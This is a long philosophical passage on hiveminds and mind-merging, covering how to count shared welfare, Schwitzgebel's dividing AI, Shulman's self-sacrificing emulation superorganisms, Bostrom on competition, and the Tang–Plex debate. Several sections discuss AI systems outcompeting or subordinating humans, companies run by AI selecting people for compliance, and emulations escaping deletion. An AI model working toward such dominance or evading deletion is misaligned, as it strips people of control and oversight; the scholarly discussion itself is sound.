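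Roelofs and Sebo recommend counting each state once, even if it is shared, but they argue that most of what makes a pain bad may lie outside the shared sensation. A pain can frighten someone, spoil her plans and leave her with a bad memory, and those effects are her own. In their example, the Hogan twins, who disagree about food, may share the taste of ketchup, but that taste has no value until it becomes part of Krista's pleasure or Tatiana's disgust.

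For example, Anna and Ben's headache might be worth −2 as a bare sensation, with a further −6 for Anna's reaction and −6 for Ben's. The total is then 50 − 2 − 6 − 6 = 36, which is much closer to the 34 we get by counting the headache twice than to the 42 we get by counting it once. If they went on to share their fears, plans and memories too, their two reactions would also merge into one, and the headache would count for only −8. Their pleasures would merge in the same way, so by the time they had merged completely, they would have half as many pains and half as many pleasures.

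Some evidence suggests that how good or bad an experience is depends on its context. People enjoy horror films, and some find an achievement more satisfying because it hurt. But Roelofs and Sebo concede that neuroscientists might find that unpleasantness comes from a self-contained system in the brain. If Anna and Ben shared that system, they would also share most of the badness of their headache, and counting it once would ignore much of what one of them suffered.

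*Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* (Javier-Castellanos 2023) takes the other side. In its example, Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, and Manuel is going to split into two people. If both of those people already share his body, giving him the only painkiller seems to help more people than giving it to Jimena. Javier-Castellanos argues against the reply that the two share a single pain, so the pill would relieve no more pain in him than in her. Roelofs and Sebo report his objection that it is a mistake to care about pains in themselves, because a pain is bad only for the being who feels it. They think their own view avoids this objection because it places much of the badness in each person's wider experience.

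All this assumes that two minds can share an experience and remain two. According to one version of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, minds connected closely enough to share an experience immediately become one mind. If so, a small upgrade to Anna and Ben's link could turn two lives into one, with no period of partial overlap.

If this theory is wrong, there could be a hivemind in the broad sense, in which the members stay conscious and the whole is conscious too. If a thousand members each had welfare of 10 and the whole had separate welfare of 500, the total would be 10,500. But if all the whole's pleasures were also its members' pleasures, counting each one once would leave the total at 10,000. The whole could also feel differently from its members. Roelofs and Sebo think it could easily be pleased while each of a million small parts was displeased. If a thousand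 members each had welfare of −1 and the whole had 500, the total would be −500.

### The fission-fusion monster

Laws and elections have to count persons too. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike AI that can divide and merge at will. It is one individual on Monday and divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the copies recombine into one individual who remembers everything they did. On Thursday, it divides into a thousand again, but 200 of the copies go on to lead separate lives and never return.

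Suppose every citizen gets one vote and one stimulus cheque. If each copy counts as a citizen, the monster can divide just before an election and choose the winner, or just before the cheques go out and collect a thousand of them. If all the copies must share one vote and one cheque, the 200 who want to stay separate will be poor and have almost no political influence. They could escape poverty by merging back, but Schwitzgebel says this might resemble a death sentence, since each would cease to exist as a separate individual.

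A waiting period would help a little. Copies might get a vote only after living apart for five years, much as immigrants often wait for citizenship. The monster then couldn't gain votes by dividing the night before an election, but it could still divide five years ahead, and the 200 would have no vote in the meantime.

Merging creates the opposite problem. Suppose a thousand of a town's 2,500 voters fuse into one mind and keep their thousand votes. That mind then needs only 251 of the other 1,500 voters to win any election. If it gets one vote instead, people with strong political opinions have a reason not to join, and the town may neglect a mind that has replaced two-fifths of its voters.

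Punishment is just as difficult. If one of a thousand copies robs a bank and they all merge the next day, nobody can jail the robber without jailing 999 others who did nothing wrong. But letting the merged individual go would make it easy for any copy to escape justice by merging.

Whether to save a fused mind or a group of ordinary people from a fire depends on whether a bigger mind counts for more. If the fused mind has 500 units of welfare and each ordinary person has 10, someone who maximised total welfare would save the fused mind before 49 people but not before 51. Someone who gave every person equal status would save even two ordinary people before the fused mind. Schwitzgebel asks, but doesn't settle, whether a being capable of far more pleasure than any human should take priority over humans, or whether all persons are equals however much some exceed the rest.

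### What each side has to assume

A defender of the narrow hivemind can justify the fusion by arguing that the members survive, that they at least keep what matters in survival, or that only the average welfare of those still alive counts. She can also argue that the fused mind would be better off than all its members put together, but its welfare would then have to be above 10,000. Danaher and Petersen would need one of these arguments too, because even their modest claim requires the gains to make up for the losses.

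A critic of merging needs the fewest assumptions if she holds a person-affecting view. She has to show that the members cease to exist, but she doesn't have to say how happy the fused mind would be or claim that a larger population is better. Parfit's followers would say that whether the members cease to exist is an empty question or an unimportant one. A critic who holds the total view can ignore identity, but she has to estimate the fused mind's welfare and accept the case for Briggs and Nolan's machine.

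Broad hiveminds are easier to defend, because their members keep lives of their own. On the total view, a broad hivemind is defensible if its members are on average no worse off than before and the whole isn't miserable. But a defender who counts shared pleasures once for each member must count shared pains the same way. If a hundred people share every sensation, a meal worth 3 to each of them adds 300 and a toothache worth −8 takes away 800. Linking them would then be good only if their shared pleasures outweighed their shared pains.

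### Where the numbers come from

All these verdicts assume that a person's 10 and a fused mind's 500 are on the same scale. Even comparing two ordinary people is difficult. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) traces the difficulty to the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can have objective knowledge of what somebody else feels. People can usually make these comparisons anyway because other humans have similar brains and wince at similar things. A mind made from a thousand brains might not wince at all, or only a few of its bodies might.

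The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists open questions that would affect any estimate, including whether to measure the length of an experience by the clock or by how long it feels. If a fused mind thought a hundred times faster than a person, a pleasant hour on the clock could count as one hour of pleasure or as a hundred.

The agenda also includes the question of how well anyone can tell which lives fall above or below zero. A small mistake about this could change whether fusion counts as an improvement on the total view. Suppose life really becomes worth living at 9.6 on the original scale. Each of the thousand then has welfare of 0.4, or 400 altogether, while the fused mind has 490.4. Fusion is now an improvement, although nobody's life has changed. In this example, that is true whenever the true zero is above about 9.51.

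The fused mind would be a biased judge of whether merging was worth it. It would remember a thousand ordinary lives as well as its own, but it would judge them by its new tastes. An evening alone that one of its members had loved might now seem lonely to it, and that member would no longer exist as a separate person who could correct it.

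## Whether competition would produce hives, and what they would be worth

People may not get to choose between these ways of counting. If merged groups worked, traded or fought better than separate people, they could take over even if nearly everyone thought merging made the world worse. *Technology will destroy human nature* imagines large groups of people linking their brains to form a single entity that would coordinate much better than any "traditional" human. Anyone who preferred to stay separate would then have to join a group, fall behind, or find a way to stop the groups from forming. Musk and Altman describe similar pressure when they say people must merge with machines to keep up with AI.

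The worry is more plausible because ant colonies are extremely successful. Biologists have a good explanation of why ants work for their colonies, but it doesn't easily apply to people.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. A gene that makes an ant help her sister can spread even if the ant herself leaves fewer offspring, because her sister may carry the same gene. Helping spreads when

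*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a gene in one is also in the other because both inherited it from the same ancestor. Suppose an act leaves the helper with 10 fewer offspring and the recipient with 15 more.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Relatedness × benefit | Does helping spread? | Benefit needed |
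|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 7.5 | No | More than 20 |
| Ant sister | 3/4 | 11.25 | Yes | More than 13.3 |
| Exact copy | 1 | 15 | Yes | More than 10 |

Ant sisters are so closely related because male ants develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. A father therefore passes all his genes to every daughter, while the queen passes on a random half of hers. If the queen has mated with only one male, any two of her daughters share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from her.

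Between exact copies, selection favours any sacrifice that helps the recipient more than it harms the one making it. Cells in a body are nearly exact copies of each other. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's egg or sperm cells pass on the same genes.

### Why relatedness isn't enough

Eusociality, in which most members help a few breeders instead of breeding themselves, evolved often among ants, bees and wasps. Biologists once hoped the figure of 3/4 would explain why, but an ant is related to her brothers by only 1/4. If the queen produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a worker's average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Termites are also eusocial without the ants' unusual inheritance, and many bees and wasps that have it live alone.

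The number of young a wasp can help raise matters as much as how closely she is related to them. A young wasp who leaves to start a nest may well die before she raises any. If she could expect to raise two young alone, but could help her mother raise five more at home, she would pass on more of her genes by staying, even if her relatedness to each sibling were 1/2.

Colonies also have conflicts. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A queen typically mates with many males. If she mates with ten, and each fathers an equal share of the workers, the average relatedness between workers is only 0.3. A worker is then related by 0.25 to the queen's sons but by only 0.15 to another worker's sons, so she does better if the other workers don't breed. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that honeybee workers remove eggs that other workers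 have laid, which biologists call policing, and mostly spare the queen's.

Even a relatedness of 1 doesn't permanently end conflict. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of cancer, in which mutated cells keep dividing despite the body's signals to stop. People are much less closely related than the cells of a body, since even full siblings share only half their genes in the relevant sense and strangers share almost none. Ordinary genetic selection therefore gives little reason to expect human hives, unless someone finds a way to copy people.

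### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what would happen if brains could be emulated on computers. Anyone with access to an emulation could copy it as easily as any other file. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

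A superorganism's main advantage is that it can delete copies without anyone objecting. A worker is much better at her job when she is rested and interested than when she is tired or bored, and she does nothing while she sleeps. A superorganism could save an emulated worker at her best moment, start a fresh copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared about its own future would try to escape deletion.

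A superorganism could also run experiments that no school could, such as teaching a million copies in different ways, keeping the most productive, and deleting the rest. It could test saved copies exhaustively for loyalty. And it could limit its own copying to keep wages up, whereas an ordinary company would need patents and police to stop others from copying its best workers.

To see how such a group would take over a market, suppose hardware for one emulation costs $1 an hour, and competition has pushed wages down until an ordinary emulation earns exactly that. A superorganism that gets three times as much work out of the same hardware earns $3 an hour, so it can afford to make more copies. The extra labour lowers the price of work until the superorganism earns only $1 an hour. By then, an ordinary emulation earns 33 cents and can't pay for the hardware it runs on. An advantage of just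 10% would have the same result, with ordinary emulations earning 91 cents.

A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that a ban in one country would last. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. At that rate, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon dominate one that banned them.

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter from war. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, after which retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would not attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might, since it could use the spoils to build new hardware and then restore its dead from saved files, although an attack that completely destroyed the other side might not leave many spoils.

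Shulman thinks emulations could accept deletion under more than one theory of personal identity. Some would agree with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, and might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards saying that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned towards saying that she dies. Other emulations might think deletion is death but accept it, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

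Even a selfish emulation could start a superorganism. If she makes two copies of herself and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other, because otherwise each might harm the other for its own benefit. So she has a reason to train them to be less selfish than she is.

### How far the comparison with ants goes

The biological comparison holds in one important respect. If a saved worker is willing to be deleted, every copy starts out willing too, so relatedness for that trait is 1. The lineage also loses almost nothing when one copy is deleted, because the file remains. Hamilton's rule would then favour the deletion even if the benefit were small.

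But unlike an ant, whose relatedness to her sisters is fixed, an emulation can change her mind about dying. She begins to diverge from the other copies as soon as she starts to run, and after a month of separate experience she may want to keep living. Shulman proposes that members consent to deletion before their values have time to drift. This would serve the same purpose as policing in a beehive, but someone would still have to deal with a copy who withdrew her consent.

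A superorganism of this kind also has no queen. Any member could serve as the template for the next copies, so it would not be eusocial in the biologist's sense. What spreads also depends on who can pay for hardware. People can change that by law, while ant colonies have no comparable way to change the conditions under which they compete.

The argument also assumes that human emulations would be the best workers available. If AI systems that are not modelled on anyone's brain do the same work more cheaply, competition may leave no market for human emulations, even self-sacrificing ones.

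If Shulman is right, the hives that win may have few of the goods that Danaher and Petersen hope for. The copies share aims and a past, but each has its own experiences, so they have high rational unity but may have no phenomenological unity. They are not a hivemind in the narrow sense, because each copy remains a distinct individual, even if it counts for little in the group's decisions. Competition would reward the copies for being loyal and expendable, but Shulman's argument gives no reason to think it would also reward intimacy between them.

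Their lives might still be pleasant. Suppose a superorganism runs 24 copies of one woman for an hour each, instead of running her for a day. Each copy starts rested and absorbed in her work, so someone who cares about the total number of pleasant hours might prefer the 24 copies. But none of them goes home or remembers the work the next day. Someone who values variety would think 24 nearly identical hours are worth little more than one, and someone who regards each copy as a new person would think that 24 people had died.

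### Bostrom on evolution without leisure or consciousness

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could take away more than this. He rejects the idea that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life, and says it could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while gradually eliminating everything people care about.

In one of his scenarios, leisure disappears. Music, jokes, sport and love take time and resources, and their benefits may not always make up for that. If the most productive way to live is constant, repetitive work, beings who do nothing else will multiply faster than those who make time for leisure.

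In the other scenario, consciousness disappears. Uploaded people could hand over more and more of their mental tasks to specialised programs that did them better. A firm might eventually consist entirely of such programs exchanging results, with no part that resembled a person. The economy could then be immensely rich with no one conscious to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, which depends on whether minds like ours are an efficient way to organise intelligence or only the best that evolution could do with neurons.

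How bad the loss of leisure would be depends on whether "outcompeted" means owning a smaller share of wealth or being unable to survive. Suppose two equally rich groups each earn 10% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on concerts, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. After 100 years, the concertgoers own 29% of the total, and after 500 years about 1%. But after 100 years they are about 5,500 times richer than when they started. They could live very well on a shrinking share, as long as the other group didn't attack them or bid up the price of what they need. In Shulman's market, the other group does bid up that price, relative to what the concertgoers earn, until they can't afford to exist.

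Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. In this example, a 10% tax on the income of the group that never goes to concerts would make both groups grow by 9%, and neither would displace the other. But a group that escaped the tax would still grow by 10%, so the policy would have to apply everywhere. Bostrom thinks this would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI, and it would have to form before anyone spread through space beyond its reach.

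Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. Copies of one trusted official could staff a whole police force, and fresh copies could replace them before their loyalties shifted. Two hostile states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Afterwards, they could restore the inspectors from earlier backups so neither side learned the other's military secrets.

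This makes the remedy almost as worrying as the problem. Shulman recognises that the same police force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He suggests choosing and training the first emulations carefully, so that whatever they built would keep more human values. That would help only if careful developers produced the first emulations.

### Could people become a colony?

*Human societal development* reports that since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that human society is becoming an individual, one level above the person. They disagree about what that individual is. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal, by Carmel, in which a whole society gradually becomes a rudimentary organism. In another, by Andersson and Czárán, the organism is a closed group of people together with its culture, and it first appeared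 more than half a million years ago.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey sets a stricter standard. A group is an evolutionary individual only if it leaves offspring groups that resemble it, as a beehive does when it produces another hive. Human societies don't reproduce this way, though they copy one another's ideas and conquer one another.

An experiment in his 2023 paper shows how outsiders can make groups evolve as units. The researchers grew two strains of bacteria together in 60 small wells. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds, because they grew slightly faster. When they kept the yellowest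 communities each time, both strains survived, because selection between groups overcame selection within them.

In principle, a government could do the same to people. It would have to assign everyone to a group, let them have children only within that group, and forbid them to change groups. When a group met some target, it would split in two and replace a group that had failed. Rainey doubts that this system could last without constant force, because individuals would gain by breaking rules that disadvantaged them. Dividing people into breeders and sterile helpers would make it last, but he considers such a division "an infinitely remote possibility" and says it would be "truly horrific" to people alive today.

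This is good evidence against human eusociality, but it doesn't rule out the original worry. Rainey points out that one society can replace another, as grey squirrels replaced red squirrels in parts of Britain. A group of people with linked brains could displace its rivals in the same way, without producing offspring groups. To win, it would have to be better at something, and whether it would be is an open question. The earlier example of 101 voters shows that people who merge their minds too completely can make worse decisions than they would have made separately.

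### Symbiogenesis

Evolution also has a hopeful interpretation, in which separate beings become parts of a larger one without being erased. The standard example is mitochondria, which supply energy to nearly all complex cells. Their ancestor was a free-living bacterium whose partnership with another microbe became permanent. Biologists use the term symbiogenesis for the formation of new organisms through merger.

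Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks mergers of this kind explain much of how life became complex. In computer experiments published in 2024, he and his colleagues started with a pool of short random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result, and separated them. Nothing rewarded copying, but programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over. He takes this as evidence that complex things can come from simpler ones that join and then reproduce together, and he expects humans and AI to form such a partnership.

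The experiment shows that replicators can arise from random parts, but not how merging affects the welfare of the parts, because lines of code have no welfare.

### Rainey on humans and AI

Rainey thinks a human colony is nearly impossible, but he believes people and AI could easily become a joint evolutionary individual. People already reproduce, so if a law required everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents onto their child's device, children would inherit their parents' AI along with their genes. Natural selection could then act on the person and the AI together. Over generations, each might come to depend on the other until the law was no longer necessary.

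Rainey considers the objection that people could pass on hammers in the same way. He agrees that the cases are similar, but an AI system, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner and prompt her to act. This would let the two adapt to each other much faster.

Ten human generations of 25 years each take 250 years, and any AI system that exists today will be long obsolete by then. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes a faster route through businesses. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, training and decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and build a similar company. Markets would then favour the combinations of AI system and people that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that such companies would select, train and keep people according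 to how well they complied with the AI's decisions.

He doesn't assume that humans would be in charge of the resulting individual. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Humans could likewise end up essential but subordinate, and having invented AI would not prevent this.

Rainey's colleague Michael Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions left the parts with less autonomy but produced more complex and stable organisms. But stability that benefits the organism may not benefit its parts.

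The whole might not be a mind, either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to be a cognitive one. A company that spread by copying its AI system might outcompete its rivals without having any experiences of its own. All its value would then lie in the lives of its employees (and of the AI, if it has experiences), and they would have given up some of their freedom to a company that experienced no benefit from it.

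### Tang and Plex

In 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, discussed this hope with an AI safety advocate known as Plex. Tang distinguished symbiosis, where partners remain separate until the strongest eventually takes over, from symbiogenesis, where the larger being contains the smaller ones as working parts. Tang thought symbiogenesis might be more stable, and suggested that a mitochondrion still has a kind of agency within the cell.

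Plex expected competition to remove the human part, because if consulting people slows a system down, systems that consult them less will win. Tang brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vast artificial Minds run spaceships and enjoy having humans aboard, and asked whether Plex thought people today would reject such a future. Plex considered it a fairly good one, but thought it could last only because the Minds would unite against any that behaved badly. If they were rivals, those that used the fewest resources on their passengers would gradually win. Even if a rule required each ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the ships would end up giving them lives that met the rule with as few resources as possible.

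Tang agreed that somebody must be able to punish defectors, but proposed building that ability gradually, starting with individual communities. Communities would first learn to control the AI systems they already have, such as those that recommend posts on social media. Later, each community would have its own AI steward, whose goals would not extend beyond that community. Plex doubted that a powerful system would stay so limited, because unlimited systems would earn more and their owners could hide what they were doing more easily than others could detect it.

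Tang's best evidence was Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals before companies had good replacements ready on a large scale, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex replied that the world had never held back a technology as valuable as AI. The example shows that competition doesn't always win, but because the protocol was a global agreement with deadlines, it supports Bostrom's kind of remedy more than it supports local stewards.

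By the end, their views were closer than they had seemed. Both wanted some top-level protection that would prevent disasters but otherwise leave people free, and Tang said a well-coordinated society could decide to stop if the next step looked unsafe. They still disagreed, mostly about whether local cooperation could grow into such protection before competition made that impossible.

### What happens to the parts

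Supporters of symbiogenesis can answer Plex that a being made of people would have good reason to look after them, as a person looks after her cells. But a person looks after her cells only as far as it benefits her. Her body kills billions of them every day as routine maintenance, and she would have a diseased finger removed to save the rest of her body. People would mind being treated this way, though cells don't, as far as anyone knows.

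People's groups today are also very different from bodies. A mitochondrion belongs to one cell, and the cell to one body, for as long as it lives. A woman can belong to a family, a trade union, a choir and a country at the same time, and can leave the choir if it becomes unpleasant. Because her groups overlap, none of them can easily demand everything from her. Many people regard a group as a cult if it demands everything from its members and cuts them off from everyone else.

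This overlap also makes it harder for evolution to turn human groups into organisms. Rainey's imaginary government had to confine people to one group and forbid them to move, because groups whose members mix and migrate don't stay distinct enough for selection to act on them. A society that protected people's freedom to belong to several groups and to leave them would remove one of the conditions for a colony, but it would not stop copies of emulations or companies from spreading.

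Society might have to deliberately protect activities that give no competitive advantage. A firm whose employees have no other commitments may beat one whose employees go home at five to sing in a choir, and the second firm may then have to demand more of its employees. Laws that limit working hours are a small version of Bostrom's remedy, because they stop firms from competing by demanding ever longer hours.

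## Consent, exit and control of the link

In fiction, people seldom join a hivemind willingly and, unlike members of a choir, can seldom leave. Some of the dread that hiveminds inspire may therefore be about force and captivity more than about sharing a mind. Comparing hives that recruit in different ways gives a rough idea of how much of the dread this explains.

### Four ways into a hivemind

The Borg of Star Trek tell their victims that resistance is futile and absorb them without asking permission. Danaher and Petersen point out that viewers find the Borg more insidious than an enemy that only kills, because the Borg turn people into parts of the enemy. In a footnote, they suggest that this failure to seek consent is plausibly what makes the Borg villains.

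The hive in the television series *Pluribus*, which began in 2025, is much nicer. An alien virus links billions of people, who "think and feel as one entity", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pluribus*. Only 13 people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a novelist who wants to undo the linking. The hive can't lie, won't even pick an apple from a tree, and won't convert Carol without her consent, according to Miltimore, in *'Pluribus' Is About Much More Than 'the Warmth of Collectivism'*. But it didn't ask the billions already in it, and many people died in the takeover, including Carol's partner. Reason's *Resisting the Hive Mind Virus in PLUR1BUS* (2026) adds that the hive still hopes to absorb Carol eventually, for what it considers her own good.

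Danaher and Petersen describe the other two routes. In one, a visiting collective asks each person's permission, and in the other, people drift in gradually through convenient devices. RPTU's *The End of the ‘I’* interprets even the *Pluribus* hive partly in the second way, more as an extrapolation of what is already happening than as a takeover.

| Case | Consent | Exit | Happiness | Uniformity |
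|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Borg | None | None offered | Not promised | Very high |
| The *Pluribus* hive | None from the billions, but the hive asks Carol | The hive won't say whether it is possible | Members seem content | Very high |
| The collective that asks | From each person | Only if members stay distinct | Hoped for | Depends on how far members merge |
| Gradual drift | To each device, but not to the result | Easy at first, probably harder later | Unknown | Rises slowly |

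A collective that asks people before joining them to it is roughly the Borg with consent added. Consent removes much of what is wrong with the Borg, since anyone who wants to stay separate can. The hive in *Pluribus* is kind, but it still wrongs people by taking nearly everyone by force. Its members' contentment doesn't excuse the takeover, because the virus that joined them also made them content.

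Even if everyone had agreed to join the *Pluribus* hive and nobody had died, some people would still dislike the result. In The New Republic's *In “Pluribus,” Groupthink Spells the End of Art*, a member of the hive calls works "equally wonderful". The review describes something utopian in so much acceptance, but also something dystopian in a world without critics. This would be a loss, but it is hard to name anyone the hive would have wronged. Most of the wrong in stories about hiveminds seems to come from force and deception, but consent would not prevent the loss of separate people and their different opinions.

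### A defence of the *Pluribus* hive

QOSHE's *In Defense of the Hive Mind* (2026), an essay reposted from Foreign Policy, begins with Jack Finney's 1955 novel *The Body Snatchers*, in which aliens grow copies of people in pods and replace the originals with these docile automatons. Many readers took the novel as a warning about the Soviet Union. Carol alludes to the same story when she says everyone has seen this film and knows it doesn't end well.

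The essay argues that *Pluribus* is different because joining its benign collective "might actually be leveling up". It suggests that people's instinct to resist may be mistaken, like a luddite's belief that any technology he doesn't understand is evil. The essay also treats the series as a kind of prediction about a society led by AI, and calls it daring for raising the possibility that automated decision-making might be the only cure for modern life.

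The series gives this view some support. One of the immune survivors, Koumba Diabaté, points out that nobody is robbed or murdered any more and that skin colour no longer matters. But the comparison with luddites leaves out consent. Carol could be wrong about how good the joined life is and still be entitled to refuse it, just as an adult may refuse an operation that would help her. Miltimore also reports that the hive, despite its good intentions, turns out to be bad at producing food, which is a serious problem for a world of 8.1 billion people.

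The hive also makes it harder to refuse. One of Carol's angry outbursts upsets its equilibrium and kills many people, and other survivors blame her. Many of the 13 wish to join, and Reason notes that their friends and family are already part of the hive. If they said yes, their consent could be sincere and in a sense free, but the takeover would have helped produce it, and their consent wouldn't excuse the takeover.

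Consent also has to be informed. When Carol asks whether the virus can be reversed, the hive evades the question, sulks or refuses to answer, according to the Washington Examiner's *In Pluribus, the apocalypse arrives with a smile*. So even a hive that can't lie can withhold what a person most needs to know before deciding whether to join.

### Does consent mean anything in a hive?

Danaher and Petersen consider two objections to their condition that nobody should be forced to join a hivemind. One is that consent makes sense only in an individualist world, where each person has her own life to decide about. If a society has really given up individualism, its members no longer have separate lives in this sense, so asking for their consent may be pointless.

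They accept that this may be true once everyone has merged. But they note that many people still live in strongly individualist societies, and they think a move to a different way of life should respect the main moral rules of the world it starts in. In partly merged societies, where individuals and the collective matter about equally, the rule could still be justified, "even if only for legacy reasons".

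This is a reasonable answer, but if legacy were the only reason for the rule, it would offer little protection to people who hadn't finished merging. They need it most, because they still have something to lose and the collective is already strong. They also need to know who decides when the rule no longer applies. Suppose 90 of a village's 100 people merge into one mind. The village is then 90% merged if we count bodies, but only one of its 11 minds is a hivemind, and that hivemind has an obvious reason to prefer counting bodies.

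Even if consent means little among the billions in a completely merged hive, it doesn't follow that the hive may ignore outsiders. Carol is still a separate person with a life of her own. If joining would end her existence, the hive's reasons for asking her don't depend on how it treats its own parts.

### Slavery and assisted death

The other objection is that nobody can validly consent to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that consenting to slavery is a problem because it is irreversible and, more importantly, because slaves lose their freedom while keeping their sense of individuality. They think a hivemind need not put its members in that position. If members keep enough individuality, they could and should be free to withdraw. If joining ends their individuality, nobody is left to be unfree, and the closer comparison is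 with suicide or voluntary euthanasia. So anyone who thinks a person can rationally consent to her own death should also think she can rationally consent to join.

The reply leaves out a hivemind whose members survive as individuals but can't leave. Saying that members should be free to leave doesn't ensure that they will be. Suppose that after ten years Anna still has her own opinions, but she relies on the link for most of her memories, and the other members control the switch. She is an individual without freedom, which is how Danaher and Petersen describe the tragedy of slavery. The comparison with slavery therefore fails for the narrow hivemind but works fairly well for a badly designed broad one.

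The comparison with assisted death also has limits. Danaher and Petersen think consent to death is especially plausible when death brings something much more valuable, such as an end to suffering. Countries that allow assisted death usually require serious illness or suffering. A healthy 30-year-old woman who wants to dissolve into a collective wouldn't meet that requirement. Her consent might still be valid, but a doctor who would help a dying patient could reasonably refuse to help her.

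They also suggest that joining may be easier to justify than suicide, because parts of the person, including some of her sentience, continue in the hivemind. But those parts may include other people's secrets, and she can consent to giving up only her own privacy. If her sister once told her a secret, the whole collective might learn it when she joined, whereas her death would not reveal it.

### Choosing what one can't assess

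It is hard to give informed consent to a life that nobody can assess before living it. This difficulty underlies L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which came up in Danaher and Nyholm's debate. Zohny and Savulescu describe a related problem. If being rational means pursuing what is good, and merging will change what counts as good for a person, it is unclear how she can rationally decide whether to merge. Some philosophers argue that nobody can know enough to choose rationally whether to undergo a procedure that will radically alter her values.

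Suppose Anna rates an evening alone at 8 and an evening in company at 3, but after merging would rate them at 1 and 9. Replacing an evening alone with one in company would be a loss of 5 points by her present ratings and a gain of 8 by her later ones. Neither set of ratings is mistaken, so learning more facts about the link wouldn't tell her which to use.

This can't be enough to make consent invalid. People also become parents or emigrate without knowing what it will be like or how it will change them, and hardly anyone thinks they couldn't consent. But they can first talk to many others who have done it, including some who regret it. They will also still exist afterwards and can often change at least part of the arrangement. Anna would have both advantages with a mild link, but not with a complete merger, because the only one with experience she could ask would be a merged mind, and she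 would no longer exist afterwards to object.

### Who is left to leave?

Someone can leave a hivemind only if she can still form the wish to leave, she can act on it without the others' permission, and her mind can still work on its own. Nobody in a narrow hivemind meets these conditions, because by definition its members can't be recovered as separate entities. Even a sincere promise that members may leave at any time would therefore be useless.

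This also makes it hard to justify breaking up a hive from outside. White (2026), in *‘Pluribus’*, finds it unclear whether Carol is a hero or a villain when she sets out to save the world, and whether individualism is worth more than world peace. If the billions of people absorbed by the hive still exist in some form inside it, leaving them there keeps them captive. If they are gone and the hive is a new person, separating it might kill that person to replace it with people who resemble the dead. Carol can't ask the billions what they want, because only the hive can answer.

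She could appeal to what they would have said before the virus. Zohny and Savulescu discuss recording such wishes in an advance directive, which sets out what should happen to a person if she later can't decide for herself. Someone planning to merge could write that the link must be disconnected if it takes her too far from her core values.

A person who writes an advance directive might no longer want it followed by the time it applies. In Zohny and Savulescu's example, a woman with Parkinson's disease agrees to deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain reduce her tremors, and writes a directive saying that the treatment must preserve her personality. Her tremors improve, but her family notices that she has become more impulsive and that her interests have changed. Doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, but she refuses because she likes her new self.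 Following the directive would override a patient who can decide for herself, while following her present wishes would leave in place the changes she wrote it to prevent. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that directives are poorly suited to such cases.

A link that switched itself off regularly might do better. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a fully merged couple, or singular duo, who separate into their two original selves for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants an antidepressant, but one or both of the original people don't. Zohny and Savulescu think a decision would have to weigh the autonomy of all three, and that social norms would influence the answer.

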